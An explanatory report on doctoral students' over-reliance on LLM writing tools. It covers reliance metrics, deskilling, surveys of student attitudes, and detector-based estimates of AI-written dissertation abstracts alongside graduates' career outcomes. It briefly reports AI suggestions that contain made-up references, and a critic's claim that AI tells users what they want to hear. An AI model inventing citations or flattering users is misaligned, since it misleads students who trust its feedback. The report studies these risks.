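# Over-reliance on AI writing and feedback tools among graduate students: skill loss, wrong advice and tested remedies

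## What does it mean for a graduate student to rely too much on AI?

A graduate student relies too much on AI when they accept output they should have rejected, or hand the system work they need to practise. Most of these systems are large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which learn from text how to write, edit and answer questions. Researchers can observe misplaced trust by counting the bad suggestions a student accepts, but to observe the effect of missed practice they have to see how the student works without the tool.

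Master's and doctoral students use LLMs mainly to correct their language, comment on drafts, write passages, and advise on what to do next in a project. In *Generative AI and the social science PhD*, Keenan, Smith and Seyfried (2026) surveyed 308 doctoral students in the United Kingdom, ran focus groups with 23, and collected examples of each use. Some students proofread with an LLM much as they would with Word's spell checker. One asked for "all the problems with this chapter", and another used Claude as a debating partner to find weak arguments. Others used LLMs to produce cover letters or material for a wider audience. A student starting on the analysis asked Perplexity, an LLM-based search tool, which theories might be relevant to the patterns already found. In a UK study of doctoral students cited in *A Design Science Blueprint for an Orchestrated AI Assistant in Doctoral Supervision*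 (Susnjak, McIntosh and colleagues, 2025), proofreading was the most common use, at 49%, while academic writing stood at 41% and research planning at 18%.

Mistakes do much more harm in some of these uses than in others. A student can check a corrected comma by reading the sentence, but may need months to discover that a suggestion about the next experiment was bad. The uses also overlap, since a tool asked to polish a paragraph can replace "may reduce" with "reduces", which changes the argument.

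### Where judgement enters a thesis chapter

Suppose a doctoral student in education has drafted a chapter proposing to test whether weekly quizzes raise exam marks in a statistics course. She has already used her judgement to choose the question, the comparison and the claim, and she uses it again when she writes the prompt. If she writes only "comment on this chapter", the LLM has little information about the chapter's purpose. If she states the hypothesis, explains that the data come from one university and asks only about the analysis, she narrows down which feedback would be useful.

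The comments then typically arrive as a long list that ends with a single question, whether to apply them all. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) point out in *Think Before You Accept* that this layout favours accepting everything, which takes one click, over accepting only some comments, which requires evaluating and acting on each one.

Her list has five comments, modelled on those in an experiment by Tao and colleagues, who planted errors among an LLM's suggestions. One is a sound request to describe how the course recorded the quiz marks. Another supports her hypothesis with a theory whose references do not exist. A third recommends a national dataset that contains no quiz marks. According to the fourth, quizzes have no effect if the two groups' exam marks do not differ significantly. That does not follow, because a small study can miss a real difference. The last is a suggestion to move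 the hypothesis after several pages of background.

All five are written in the same confident tone, but she needs something different to check each one. She can find the false references in minutes with a library search. To reject the dataset she has to know her own project, to reject the inference she needs statistics, and to judge the advice on structure she has to know what readers of such proposals expect. She therefore uses most of her judgement in deciding what to accept or reject. She also needs some for the revision, especially if the LLM makes the changes, because she then has to check that the new version still makes her argument. A student who clicks "apply all" and submits the result skips both the decision and the final check.

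### Counting good and bad decisions

Once somebody who knows the subject has sorted the suggestions into sound and flawed, two rates describe what the student did with them:

- Over-reliance rate = flawed suggestions accepted ÷ all flawed suggestions
- Under-reliance rate = sound suggestions rejected ÷ all sound suggestions

Appropriate reliance means keeping both over-reliance and under-reliance low. Suppose a longer list has ten comments, six sound and four flawed, and the student accepts five of the sound ones and three of the flawed ones. Her over-reliance rate is 3/4 (75%), and her under-reliance rate is 1/6 (about 17%). The table compares her with three other hypothetical students who received the same list.

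| Student | Sound accepted (of 6) | Flawed accepted (of 4) | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Right decisions (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The student above | 5 | 3 | 75% | 17% | 6 |
| Accepts everything | 6 | 4 | 100% | 0% | 6 |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 100% | 4 |
| Chooses more carefully | 6 | 2 | 50% | 0% | 8 |

The first and last students both accept eight comments out of ten, so the share of advice accepted doesn't distinguish them. The number of right decisions isn't enough either, because the first student rejected one good comment along with one bad one and so got no more decisions right than the student who accepts everything. With only four flawed comments, a single decision moves the over-reliance rate by 25 percentage points, so the rates become informative only over many students or many drafts.

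Researchers do not all use these formulas. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on decisions made with AI advice. Ten of them judged reliance, as here, by whether people ended up following correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. Another ten measured how often people who began with a wrong answer switched to correct advice, and how often people who began with a right answer rejected incorrect advice. The first method credits a student with discernment even if she accepted a sound comment only because she already planned to make the change. The second avoids this problem, but it requires a record of what the person thought before seeing the advice, and a student who asks for comments on a chapter has often formed no view of the passage being discussed. Some formulas also divide only by the cases in which the person and the AI first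 disagreed, so a 40% over-reliance rate in one study may not be equivalent to 40% in another.

The under-reliance rate is a less clear measure of error than the over-reliance rate, because a student may have good reason to decline a sound suggestion but has none to cite a reference that does not exist. Tao and colleagues note that whether a sound suggestion helps can depend on what the writer is trying to do.

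Automation bias, the tendency to accept automated recommendations without enough checking, partly explains high over-reliance. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (Greengrass, 2026) describes two forms of it in doctors' work. In errors of commission, a doctor replaces a correct judgement with incorrect advice. In errors of omission, a doctor misses a problem because no alert appeared. Students can make both kinds of error when writing a thesis, but the rates above count only errors of commission. For example, if the LLM's ten comments leave out the fact that the quiz group also had a different teacher, and the student therefore assumes there is no problem, her over-reliance rate stays the same.

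### Better work, lost skill and skill never gained

A student could score perfectly on both rates and still rely on AI too much in the other sense, by handing over work that she needs to practise. Psychologists use the term cognitive offloading for moving a mental operation, such as recalling, summarising or ranking, to an external aid. It is often harmless, as when software formats a bibliography. It is more worrying when the student has yet to master the operation, including the checking itself. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (Yan, Greiff and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised study in which undergraduates writing essays left the AI system to assess their drafts against the marking criteria.

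Relying on AI can have three outcomes, which discussions of its effects often conflate. The student may produce better work while she has the tool. She may lose a skill she once had, which researchers call deskilling or skill erosion. Or she may never acquire the skill because the tool did the work that would have taught her, which the medical literature calls never-skilling. The first outcome can occur with either of the others. Greengrass adds mis-skilling, in which a person learns the system's errors as if they were true.

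Yan and colleagues show how easily immediate success on a task can be mistaken for learning. They cite a meta-analysis of 69 studies on ChatGPT and student learning, which found an average benefit of 0.7 standard deviations, a large effect in education. They suspect that most of this benefit reflects immediate success. Figures in *The Wrong Test* (2026), a blog post on assessment, support their suspicion. Of the 51 studies that contributed to the performance estimate, nine let students use ChatGPT during the assessment, 33 did not report whether they allowed it, and only nine clearly prohibited it.

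Researchers can separate these outcomes only by testing students without the tool. Three students might each score 80 on a literature review written with an LLM, but on a similar task without it, one scores 70 and the other two score 50. One of those two might have been able to score 70 before she started using the tool, while the other never could. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a framework for medical training, treats deskilling as the most visible kind of failure because earlier assessments had shown competence. Without such a record, Greengrass observes, severe loss and never having learned may look the same on a single unaided assessment. He predicts that retraining should restore a lost skill faster than it builds one that never formed. This is a plausible way to tell the two apart, but it still needs testing in this setting.

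An earlier score is not enough either. The student's score might have fallen from 70 to 50 because the second task was harder, or because the student spent a year on fieldwork and wrote nothing. The student who stayed at 50 failed to learn something only if similar students without the tool improved in the meantime. Both cases call for a comparison group, preferably one formed by random assignment.

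*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a much-discussed colonoscopy study that shows how hard it is to tell whether using AI erodes skill. In examinations done without AI, experienced doctors found precancerous growths 28.4% of the time before their clinics introduced it and 22.4% of the time afterwards. The drop is a reason for concern, but the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, the study covered only 19 doctors, and secondary measures such as the number of growths found per examination did not fall significantly. The study also had no comparison group of doctors who carried on without AI over the same months, so it cannot establish whether AI use eroded the doctors' skills.

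The timing of a test also matters, because a student can do well at first and forget the material a week later. Yan and colleagues therefore ask for delayed tests and for tests on new kinds of problem. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, tested undergraduates without AI immediately and again a week later. They found that gains lasted for students who had used AI as a tutor but faded for those who had it write for them. Unassisted tests can therefore show that a tool helped, so they are worth running even when no one expects harm.

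Asking students whether they are learning can be misleading because of the illusion of learning, the belief that one has mastered something because the assisted work went smoothly. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) cites evidence that learners who practise with support tend to overestimate their understanding, and that students who had practised with unrestricted access to an LLM did not recognise their own decline in a later exam without it. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) traces the illusion to research from before LLMs, which showed that people confuse how easily something comes to mind now with how well they have stored it. If so, the features that students rate most highly, such as immediate answers, may teach them least.

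### Why the question differs for doctoral students

Most of this applies to anyone who studies with an LLM, but the stakes are higher in doctoral work, partly because researchers find their own mistakes while writing. Tao and colleagues, drawing on decades of research on composition, treat revision as a way to understand a problem more deeply. In the quiz study, for example, a student who writes that quizzes raised marks has to say compared with whom, and she may then notice that the students who took the quizzes had also attended more classes. If an LLM writes the sentence, it may read well and still leave the flaw in place.

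A doctorate is also supposed to teach a student to judge research independently. Susnjak and colleagues describe candidates as moving towards "accountable authorship" by taking responsibility for tasks such as framing a question and defending a choice of method. On that view, a student who produces a sound thesis but cannot defend the method without the tool has missed part of the training. One student in focus groups run by Keenan and colleagues was grateful to have coded interviews by hand before AI tools appeared. The student thought the process was essential and doubted that anybody would now spend hundreds of hours on it.

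Never-skilling is probably the greater danger for graduate students, even those who arrive with strong records. Greengrass argues that senior doctors are in effect novices when they meet an unfamiliar condition, and that they may seek the most help in those cases, where working the problem out would teach them most. He presents this as a hypothesis to be tested. The same reasoning applies to doctoral students, who spend much of their time on methods and literatures that are new to them.

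Supervisors could correct for some of this, but they have little time. *Charting the STEM PhD student landscape* (Powell, 2025) reports that 48% of the 568 US respondents to *Nature*'s 2025 survey of doctoral students had less than an hour a week with their supervisor. Worldwide the share was about half, and an editorial in *Nature* (2025) put it at 61% in the United Kingdom and 60% in Germany. These are students' own estimates, but universities' workload rules are consistent with them. According to Susnjak and colleagues, the rules often allow 50 to 80 hours per student per year, or roughly one to one and a half hours a week for everything a supervisor does. Scarce supervision makes an LLM more attractive because it answers at any hour. It also leaves fewer chances for anyone to catch a flawed suggestion that the student has already accepted.

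## What do graduate students say about their use of AI and its effects on them?

Most doctoral students surveyed about AI say they use it, and most also have misgivings. Springer Nature, which publishes *Nature*, ran the largest of these surveys with a London research consultancy in May and June 2025, and 3,785 PhD students in 107 countries responded (Nature Research, *Nature's Graduate Survey 2025*, 2025). Angelini and Lyrvall reanalysed the answers in *Normative boundaries of AI in scientific work* (2026). About three-quarters of the respondents were in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and the rest were in medicine and health. About 53% used AI tools for their doctoral research daily or weekly, 31% monthly or yearly, and 16% never. Among the 568 respondents studying in the United States, Powell reports, 45% used the tools at least weekly.

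Social scientists may use AI somewhat less. Keenan and colleagues surveyed 308 students in the UK between May and November 2025, recruiting them at first through a newsletter and university contacts in Scotland and later through training leads in the rest of the UK. Of these students, 77% had used generative AI for their studies, including those who were "just experimenting with different tools", and 36% used it at least weekly. The gap between this 36% and *Nature*'s 53% may not reflect a difference between disciplines, because the surveys covered different countries, and *Nature* asked about AI tools as a whole whereas Keenan and colleagues asked how often students used each one. All these answers date from 2025, and use may well be higher now.

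### Who answers a survey about AI?

People chose whether to take part in both surveys, and a large number of responses does not correct for the bias this can cause. If *Nature* had drawn its 3,785 respondents at random, its percentages would usually be accurate to within about 1.6 percentage points. But if, for example, 40% of all doctoral students use AI every week and they are twice as likely as other students to respond, 57% of the responses will come from weekly users. The bias could also run the other way if students who dislike AI are keener to say so. Angelini and Lyrvall therefore warn against using the sample to estimate how common each attitude is among PhD students in general.

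Keenan and colleagues' first three focus groups attracted mostly students who liked AI, so the researchers advertised for "AI concerned" students and held three more. The 23 participants therefore hold a wide range of opinions, but the balance between enthusiasts and critics reflects how they were recruited.

For *Doctoral education in Europe today* (2025), the European University Association surveyed universities instead of students. This avoided relying on student volunteers, but it meant that staff answered on candidates' behalf. Each university could send one reply, from a vice-rector, dean, head of a doctoral school or someone in a similar role. *The Rise of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* (Marti, 2025) reports the answers from 217 universities in 37 countries to a question about how far their doctoral candidates used AI for research. At 49% of the universities, staff said that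 candidates used AI as auxiliary support, and at another 18% they said that it played a key role both as support and in the research itself. Only 4% said that AI played no role.

Times Higher Education's *Two-thirds of universities report AI use among doctoral students* (2026) accurately gives a share of universities in its headline, which readers could mistake for a share of students. A university could have reported AI use whether a handful of its candidates used it or nearly all did. The most informative result is probably that 23% of the universities did not know how their candidates were using AI.

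### Why students use it

Students often use AI for work that they consider secondary to the thesis. One student in the UK focus groups, whose project was qualitative, had it write code to filter a dataset and find participants. The student estimated that this would otherwise have taken two weeks, and preferred to use that time for analysis and theory. Another had saved hundreds of references, worked closely with a few, and used AI to get through the rest. The first student got less practice in programming but more in the work central to the thesis, which seems a sensible exchange. The second case is harder to judge, because deciding which sources deserve attention is part of learning a field.

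A few students set up AI tools to make themselves think. One spent a year developing a custom chatbot around a theoretical framework and instructed it to answer any question about a concept with three questions that would lead towards the definition. Another had a chatbot criticise a conference poster from a marketing executive's point of view.

Some students also find an AI system easier to approach than their supervisor. Gower (2025), in *Promoting and Supporting the Ethical Use of AI in Graduate Education*, quotes a description of ChatGPT as "a private, judgement-free platform". A student who is embarrassed to ask a basic question may prefer the chatbot even when the supervisor has time to answer. Gower, who directs the UK Council for Graduate Education, thinks that AI could free supervision meetings for more valuable discussion. He also warns that if students hide their use of it, supervisors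 may overestimate what the students know.

AI can help students who write in a second language in more basic ways. Angelini and Lyrvall summarise interviews by Hoomanfard and Shamsi (2025) with such doctoral students, who used generative AI to improve their language, clarify concepts and summarise texts. Only 15% of *Nature*'s respondents came from countries that Angelini and Lyrvall class as English-speaking, so most of the others probably write their papers in a language they had to learn. An LLM gives them some of the help that native speakers don't need or that richer students can buy from an editor. Rashid (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Generative AI Writing Tools*, interviewed 14 PhD researchers about tools including ChatGPT, Grammarly and Claude. They reported gains in both confidence and efficiency. However, Gower points out that LLMs may make academic prose more uniform, when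 one aim of graduate study is to find one's own voice.

Finally, some students think they will need AI skills in their careers. In the UK focus groups, the more enthusiastic members commonly expected employers inside and outside universities to require them. Many students do not feel ready. In a survey of about 1,500 PhD students in Denmark by the trade union DM (2025) and a network of PhD associations, 52% said they had the skills to use AI in their research and 31% said they did not. Most of the 31% were learning them or planned to.

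### Where they draw the line

*Nature*'s respondents also rated how comfortable they were using AI tools, "e.g. ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude", for various research activities. The table groups the counts that Angelini and Lyrvall report for five of these activities.

| Activity | Comfortable | Uncomfortable | Neither, or don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising literature | 52% | 31% | 17% |
| Tracking literature | 43% | 35% | 22% |
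| Writing a research article | 31% | 50% | 19% |
| Designing experiments | 30% | 45% | 24% |
| Collecting and analysing data | 29% | 50% | 21% |

Students in the United States were more reluctant. According to Powell, 42% were comfortable using AI to summarise literature, but only 16% were comfortable using it to write an article.

The averages combine several kinds of student, which Angelini and Lyrvall separated with latent class analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of people with similar patterns of answers. About a third (34%) were uncomfortable with AI for all five activities, 16% were comfortable with it for all five, and 7% mostly answered "don't know". The largest group, at 44%, was more willing to use AI for the literature than for anything else. Angelini and Lyrvall call this attitude a "division of labour", in which students keep for themselves the tasks closest to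 a researcher's own contribution. But 33% of this group were also comfortable with AI for writing an article, compared with 60% for summarising, and another quarter chose "neither" for writing.

Comfort is also an imperfect guide to what students think is right, as Angelini and Lyrvall acknowledge. A student who thinks AI-written prose is acceptable but reads badly would also feel uncomfortable using it. "Writing a research article" covers both correcting the grammar of a finished draft and generating the discussion section, which a student might judge very differently. The activities did not include getting comments on a draft, so the results provide little evidence about how students regard AI feedback.

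The UK focus groups help fill this gap. Participants commonly accepted AI for routine tasks, help with expression and developing ideas, but commonly rejected it for generating original knowledge or interpreting data. They disagreed about which tasks were routine. One student would have hated to see people hand over interview coding (labelling passages by theme), but thought it useful to ask an AI system afterwards whether anything was missing. Another had spent four "horrible" months coding interviews by hand, then uploaded about 60 hours of them to an AI system, which analysed them in an hour. That student now asks the system for quotations when writing.

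Participants also commonly considered it illegitimate to enter research data or their own work into an AI tool. That rule would forbid the 60-hour upload. It would also forbid one survey respondent's request for all the problems with a chapter, if the student had to supply the text. Some students evidently work by different rules from the ones their peers endorse in a discussion, so the stated norms are not good evidence of behaviour.

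The second-language writers Hoomanfard and Shamsi interviewed were unsure where legitimate help ended and plagiarism began, and whether they should disclose using AI. Writers with less command of English are also less likely to notice when an LLM has changed a claim while polishing their text. Doctoral researchers described in a 2025 Times Higher Education article had a more general worry. They wondered how much they could use generative AI, and for which tasks, before the work stopped being theirs.

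Keenan and colleagues found that only 20% of respondents had ever discussed generative AI openly within their supervisory team, and some were too afraid of being judged to raise it. One student called it "a can of worms that no one wants to open". The 20% appears to depend on how the researchers interpreted written answers, because the questionnaire asked about the team's approach in an open question. Still, it fits with the finding that many universities do not know how their candidates use AI. Only 21% of those who used AI had ever had guidance or training on it.

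Gower cites a survey of 75 UK doctoral researchers in which 12%, or about nine people, said they had included AI-generated text in their doctoral writing without declaring it. The true share could be higher, because the survey asked respondents to admit to possible misconduct. Studies that measure AI text in finished dissertations do not depend on such admissions.

### Students who refuse

About a quarter of the respondents to the UK survey strongly objected to using generative AI, citing academic and personal integrity or its environmental and economic impact. A similar share, 23%, had never used it, but the two groups may not be the same people, since some students may avoid AI because it doesn't help with their project and others may use it occasionally despite objecting to it.

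Critics in the focus groups thought that AI produces "a vanilla average" in place of original work and tells users what they want to hear. One suspected that the tool's novelty makes it seem to save more time than it does. Another said that people who rely on it "stop thinking" and so lose the skills that a doctorate should develop. Researchers can test the claims about time and skill. Other objections, such as those to the electricity LLMs consume or to their training on other people's work, do not depend on whether AI helps students to learn or improves their essays.

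Keenan and colleagues found that attitudes did not vary noticeably with the year in which students had started or with their discipline, so there is no sign that the refusers are the older cohorts or that the disagreement will fade as they graduate. Angelini and Lyrvall also found no clear difference between students in their first two years and those further on, but they did find that students in science and engineering were more likely than those in medicine and health to be uncomfortable with AI in general.

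### Do students think that AI is weakening their skills?

Many students believe that AI weakens skills, but it is less clear whether they mean their own. Nature's *AI and the PhD student* (2026), an article based partly on the 2025 survey, reports global figures, some of which were excerpted by the news aggregator Briefly. According to that excerpt, 81% of respondents did not fully trust AI tools, and 65% feared that AI makes people worse at thinking, doing research and writing. In the same survey, three-quarters thought that AI could help students work more efficiently, and 71% considered it acceptable to use in support of their studies.

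The statement on Powell's slides is "I do not fully trust AI tools", and 81% agreed with it. A student who uses an LLM every day and checks every reference could agree as readily as one who refuses to use it, so the figure is less negative than it looks. Anyone who relies on AI appropriately should agree, since the tools make mistakes. The remaining 19% might be more concerning if they include people who accept an LLM's output without checking it, but the survey did not measure that.

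The 65% figure is about AI's effect on skills in general, and respondents may have been thinking of many people, including undergraduates whose essays they mark. One researcher quoted in *Nature*'s article calls AI "a blessing" for researchers today but says it "has made students lazy". She learned by reading and practising for hours before such tools existed, and she worries about the next generation. If most of the 65% reasoned as she did, hardly any of them may have noticed a decline in their own skills.

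Interviews and observation get closer to students' personal experience. Rashid's 14 interviewees worried about becoming dependent on the tools and about inaccurate output. *Exploring the impact of AI on research practices* (2025), an ethnographic study of doctoral students using ChatGPT, found that it made research more accessible and helped them work across disciplines, but raised concerns about relying on it for knowledge they could not check. Both studies are useful for describing how dependence might develop, but they are small, and students' fear of becoming dependent is not evidence that they have lost a skill.

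Some of this unease may also predate the current tools. *Students' perceptions of the benefits and drawbacks of technology* (Akbar, 2026) reports a survey of 310 doctoral students, mostly at UK universities, who were recruited by availability between November 2021 and November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. Akbar later interviewed 16 students. They described digital technology in general much as students now describe AI. It made them more efficient and gave them more control over their research, but they felt they were losing personal control through distraction and compulsive use. Akbar lists AI among the main areas of concern, but the survey came before ChatGPT, so it cannot show how LLMs have affected students' skills.

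Even asking students directly whether their skills have declined would have limits. Students can describe fairly reliably which tools they use, what they use them for, and whether they feel anxious about it. They are much worse at judging what they have learned, because the illusion of learning leads them to overestimate it. They can also overestimate the harm, as when a student who has not written for months feels rusty and blames the LLM.

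It would be more useful to ask students how hard they find a particular task, such as outlining a chapter, without AI. Keenan and colleagues' questionnaire did not include such a question. The answers would still be subjective, but they would at least describe the student's own recent attempt at the task. They would be most informative for students who had once done the task alone. A student who has written every literature review with an LLM has no unaided review for comparison, and may sincerely report that nothing has changed.

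## How much of doctoral dissertations is written by AI, and what follows for graduates?

In the first five months of 2026, about 29% of new US dissertations in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) had an abstract that a commercial detector flagged as AI writing. This figure comes from *How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI?* (Gross, Shvadron and Zhang, 2026), which examined the dissertations of about 226,000 people who graduated between 2019 and May 2026. Earlier research on AI text in dissertations had mostly covered single universities or fields. The 29% figure doesn't measure how much of each dissertation an LLM wrote.

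### How the researchers measured AI writing

Gross and colleagues collected abstracts from ProQuest, a database of dissertations, and from the repositories of universities missing from it. Their sample closely matches the National Science Foundation's annual census of new doctorates. The sample is nearly complete for the life, physical and mathematical sciences and covers 85% of engineering, so its gaps probably matter much less than detector errors.

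The researchers ran every abstract through version 3.3.2 of Pangram, a neural network trained to tell human text from AI text. An abstract is a small and unusual part of a dissertation, because students often write it last, and someone who drafted five chapters alone might still ask an LLM to summarise them. The researchers also ran Pangram on a random sample of complete dissertations from every field and year, and confirmed that AI writing in the abstract is a good sign of AI writing in the full text. This supports classifying a dissertation by its abstract, but it does not mean that an LLM wrote 29% of all the sentences. In many sciences the chapters are co-authored papers, so some of the AI text may have come from a co-author.

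Pangram gave the team free credits and a discount, which is a good reason to look at other researchers' tests of the detector.

Gross and colleagues tracked graduates into work by matching them to LinkedIn profiles supplied by Revelio Labs, a workforce data company. The team had worked with such records before, when they assembled data on US STEM doctorates back to 1950 for Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues' *Funding the U.S. Scientific Training Ecosystem*. For some graduates, they also used the location of the person's school or first degree as a proxy for country of origin and native language. Their programme rankings come from a 2011 National Research Council assessment, so "lower-ranked" programmes are those that ranked low 15 years ago.

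### Growth since 2023

Gross and colleagues found no AI writing in dissertations filed before 2023. *使用AI撰写论文的博士生不太可能留在学术界* (李, 2026), a Chinese news article on *Nature*'s coverage of the study, reports that Pangram flagged 1.7% of abstracts in 2023, 18.8% in 2025 and 29.4% in January to May 2026. The rate was highest in mathematics and computer science, at 36%. It was also higher among students from non-English-speaking countries and in lower-ranked programmes.

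Philosophers seem to use AI less. Weinberg (2026) asked the same team to analyse his own discipline for *AI Use in STEM and Philosophy Dissertations*, and they found AI writing in 1.3% of dissertations in 2024, 7.8% in 2025 and 11.1% so far in 2026. The last figure covers only about a quarter of the dissertations expected this year. The team also used a newer version of Pangram and had trouble identifying philosophy dissertations in ProQuest, which appeared to show only one from Stanford's philosophy department in a decade. Still, the increase is large enough that even sizeable errors in these figures would not erase it.

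Doctoral students are not unusual among researchers in using AI to write. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *How do we know if writing is AI?*, ran Pangram on economics papers and found at least one AI-written passage of 300 words in roughly 25% of working papers from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) and almost 50% of economics papers on the preprint server arXiv. NTU's *How Much of the Scientific Literature Is Generated by AI?* (2026) found such a passage in a smaller share of biomedical papers from 2025, 12.4%. These percentages are not directly comparable with the 29%, because the detector can flag any of many passages in a whole paper but only one in an abstract.

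### What detector errors do to the 29%

A detector can miss AI text, and it can raise a false alarm on human text. Let p be the true share of abstracts with AI writing, s the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of human abstracts that it wrongly flags. The share flagged, q, is then made up of correct and false alarms:

q = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives the corrected estimate:

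p = (q − f) ÷ (s − f)

If the detector catches 90% of AI abstracts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones, then with a flagged share of q = 0.294, the true share is 0.284 ÷ 0.89, or about 32%. This is slightly higher than the flagged share because the detector misses more AI abstracts than it wrongly flags human ones.

Abstracts from before 2023 can be used to estimate f, the false-positive rate. Almost no student could have used an LLM to write one, so p was close to zero, nearly every flag must have been a false alarm, and q roughly equals f. If Pangram's flag rate for those years rounds to 0.0%, f was below 0.05%, far less than the 1% assumed above. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) reports a similarly low rate from an independent test, in which Pangram wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human-written abstracts (0.02%).

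Some detectors and scoring rules do worse. Ison's study of 40 dissertations, *Increase in AI-generated text in higher education dissertations from 2020 to 2025*, found 2.3% "AI" text in 2020, most of which must have been written by humans. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) also checked for false alarms using essays from before ChatGPT, and found many more when texts labelled "mixed" were counted along with those labelled "AI". Gross and colleagues also counted partly AI-written abstracts, but Gross reports that Pangram classed 90% of the flagged abstracts as entirely AI-generated.

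Old abstracts can't be used to estimate s, which matters more. *Turnover* tested it by having LLMs rewrite human abstracts. Pangram labelled 31.4% of the rewritten abstracts fully human in the physical sciences, 33.4% in the life sciences and 45.2% in the health sciences. The table applies these miss rates to the 29.4%.

| Assumption | s | f | Estimated true share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many false alarms | 0.90 | 0.05 | 29% |
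| Few false alarms | 0.90 | 0.01 | 32% |
| False alarms as measured | 0.90 | 0.0002 | 33% |
| Misses as measured in the physical sciences | 0.686 | 0.0002 | 43% |
| Misses as measured in the life sciences | 0.666 | 0.0002 | 44% |

The last two rows are rough estimates, because the miss rate depended strongly on which version of an LLM had done the rewriting, and nobody knows which versions the students used. Part of the rise since 2023 could also come from changes in how easily Pangram detects current models. Comparisons between fields are unreliable too, because the miss rate differs by field. If 40% of abstracts in both the physical and the health sciences were AI-written, Pangram would flag about 27% of abstracts in the physical sciences and 22% in the health sciences.

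### Does a flag mean that an LLM wrote the abstract?

The formula treats each abstract as either human or AI-written, but many are a mixture. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged none of the 2013–15 abstracts tested, yet flagged 64–80% of human-written abstracts after an LLM had lightly edited them. Those flags are correct if light editing counts as AI writing, but they are false alarms if the aim is to estimate how many students had an LLM draft the text. Testing a detector on abstracts from before 2023 cannot reveal these false alarms, because hardly anyone then had an LLM to edit with.

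This could greatly change the answer. Suppose 20% of students wrote their own abstract and had an LLM tidy it, and Pangram flagged 70% of these abstracts. The flagged ones would account for 14 of the 29 percentage points. With s = 0.9, LLMs would have drafted only about 17% of abstracts. The 29% is therefore better evidence that students use LLMs in a large and growing share of dissertations than that they have stopped writing them.

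Some detectors mistake second-language writers' prose for AI writing. *Style as a Confound* (2026) tested several detectors on academic texts written by non-native speakers between 2018 and 2022. False-alarm rates ranged from under 1% to nearly 100%. The worst detectors relied on how predictable each word is, which penalises writers who keep to common phrases.

Pangram's near-zero rate before 2023 makes such a large bias unlikely. If students from non-English-speaking countries wrote 30% of the abstracts in those years and f was 0.05% overall, their own rate would have been about 0.17% (0.05% ÷ 0.3) even if every false alarm had been for their abstracts. That is far too small to explain why Pangram flags them more often now. The 2019–2022 rate by country of origin would still be worth publishing, and Gross and colleagues' data should allow it.

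The bound could fail for later years if people who read a lot of AI text have started to write like it. Light editing is probably the bigger problem, because students writing in a second language may more often ask an LLM to correct their English. Some of the difference between them and native speakers would then reflect language help that many supervisors would welcome.

### Where the graduates went to work

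Gross and colleagues compared graduates of the same programme and cohort and found that those with AI writing in their dissertations were less likely to enter academic research and more likely to enter industry. The pattern was strongest among students from the United States. 李 reports that among graduates with a first degree from a US institution, AI users were 17% less likely to work in academia and 16% more likely to work in industry.

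If these are relative differences, and 40% of comparable graduates entered academia, then about 33% of the AI users did. 李's article gives no margin of error, but in a sample of this size, chance is probably not the main worry. With 3,000 AI users and 25,000 others, for example, the margin of error on that seven-point gap would be about two points.

Comparing AI users with non-users in the same programme is essential because careers differ so much between fields. *A Tale of Two Fields?*, which linked doctoral graduates to their tax records, found large disparities between fields in how many became faculty, postdocs or industry employees. In a hypothetical computer science programme, 36% of students use AI and 70% of all graduates enter industry, while in an ecology programme of the same size the figures are 15% and 30%. Even if AI users and non-users within each programme had identical careers,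 pooling the two programmes would put 58% of AI users in industry and 47% of non-users.

The career result may also have changed between drafts. Gross and colleagues issued the paper through the NBER on 5 October 2026. In the abstract that Weinberg later quoted, AI users were more likely to enter "non-tenure-track roles or industry". The version of 20 October mentions only industry, so the finding on non-tenure-track posts may be less secure.

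Most of the flagged graduates finished in 2025 or 2026, so the outcomes are first jobs. People also write their own LinkedIn profiles, and someone looking for work in industry has more reason to keep one up to date than someone starting a postdoc. Missed AI text biases the measured gap in the opposite direction. If Pangram missed 31% of AI-written abstracts in 2025, about one in ten of the graduates it did not flag that year had used AI, and the measured gap would be about a tenth too small.

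### Why might AI users leave academia?

One possible reason is that they learned less. Gross and colleagues, like Tao and colleagues, think researchers often find their mistakes while writing, so a student who delegates the writing may become a weaker scientist and find it harder to get an academic post. But The Transmitter's *Betting blind on AI and the scientific mind* suggests that a student who explains an argument to an LLM still has to articulate it, and so may still do enough of the thinking.

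Timing is a problem for this explanation because many students have accepted a job before they write the abstract. An abstract written in May cannot be the reason someone failed to get a postdoc in February. It could still be a sign of years of heavy AI use that affected their training.

The second explanation is that students' career plans affect whether they use AI. A student who has an industry job starting in June may want to finish quickly, and has little reason to polish prose that future colleagues will never read. 李 reports that Gross himself thinks students who plan to leave academia may be more inclined to use AI because nobody is likely to judge them on the dissertation. This explanation fits the timing better than the first. It could also help explain why the link is weaker among graduates educated abroad. If many of them use an LLM mainly to correct their English, their use of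 it would depend less on their career plans.

AI users may also differ in ways the researchers did not measure. Two students in the same programme can have different supervisors, and one supervisor may encourage both AI use and internships in industry. Funding can also differ. The AAU, an association of research universities, describes how US agencies cancelled grants and laid off staff in 2025, and an NBER study linked the instability to growing pessimism among young researchers. Comparing students within one cohort removes the part of this shock that everyone shared. It does not remove the bias that arises if students in the laboratories that lost their grants both hurried their writing and gave up on academia.

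Gross and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot establish whether AI writing harmed anyone's research ability. Better data could separate the explanations:

- **Career plans recorded on entry.** If AI users and non-users with the same plans end up in academia equally often, the students' intentions explain most of the gap.
- **Dates of job offers and drafts.** AI use that began only after an industry offer cannot have caused the move.
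- **Unassisted tests of writing and reasoning, taken early and late in the doctorate.** Weaker training predicts that heavy users improve less than similar students who write for themselves.
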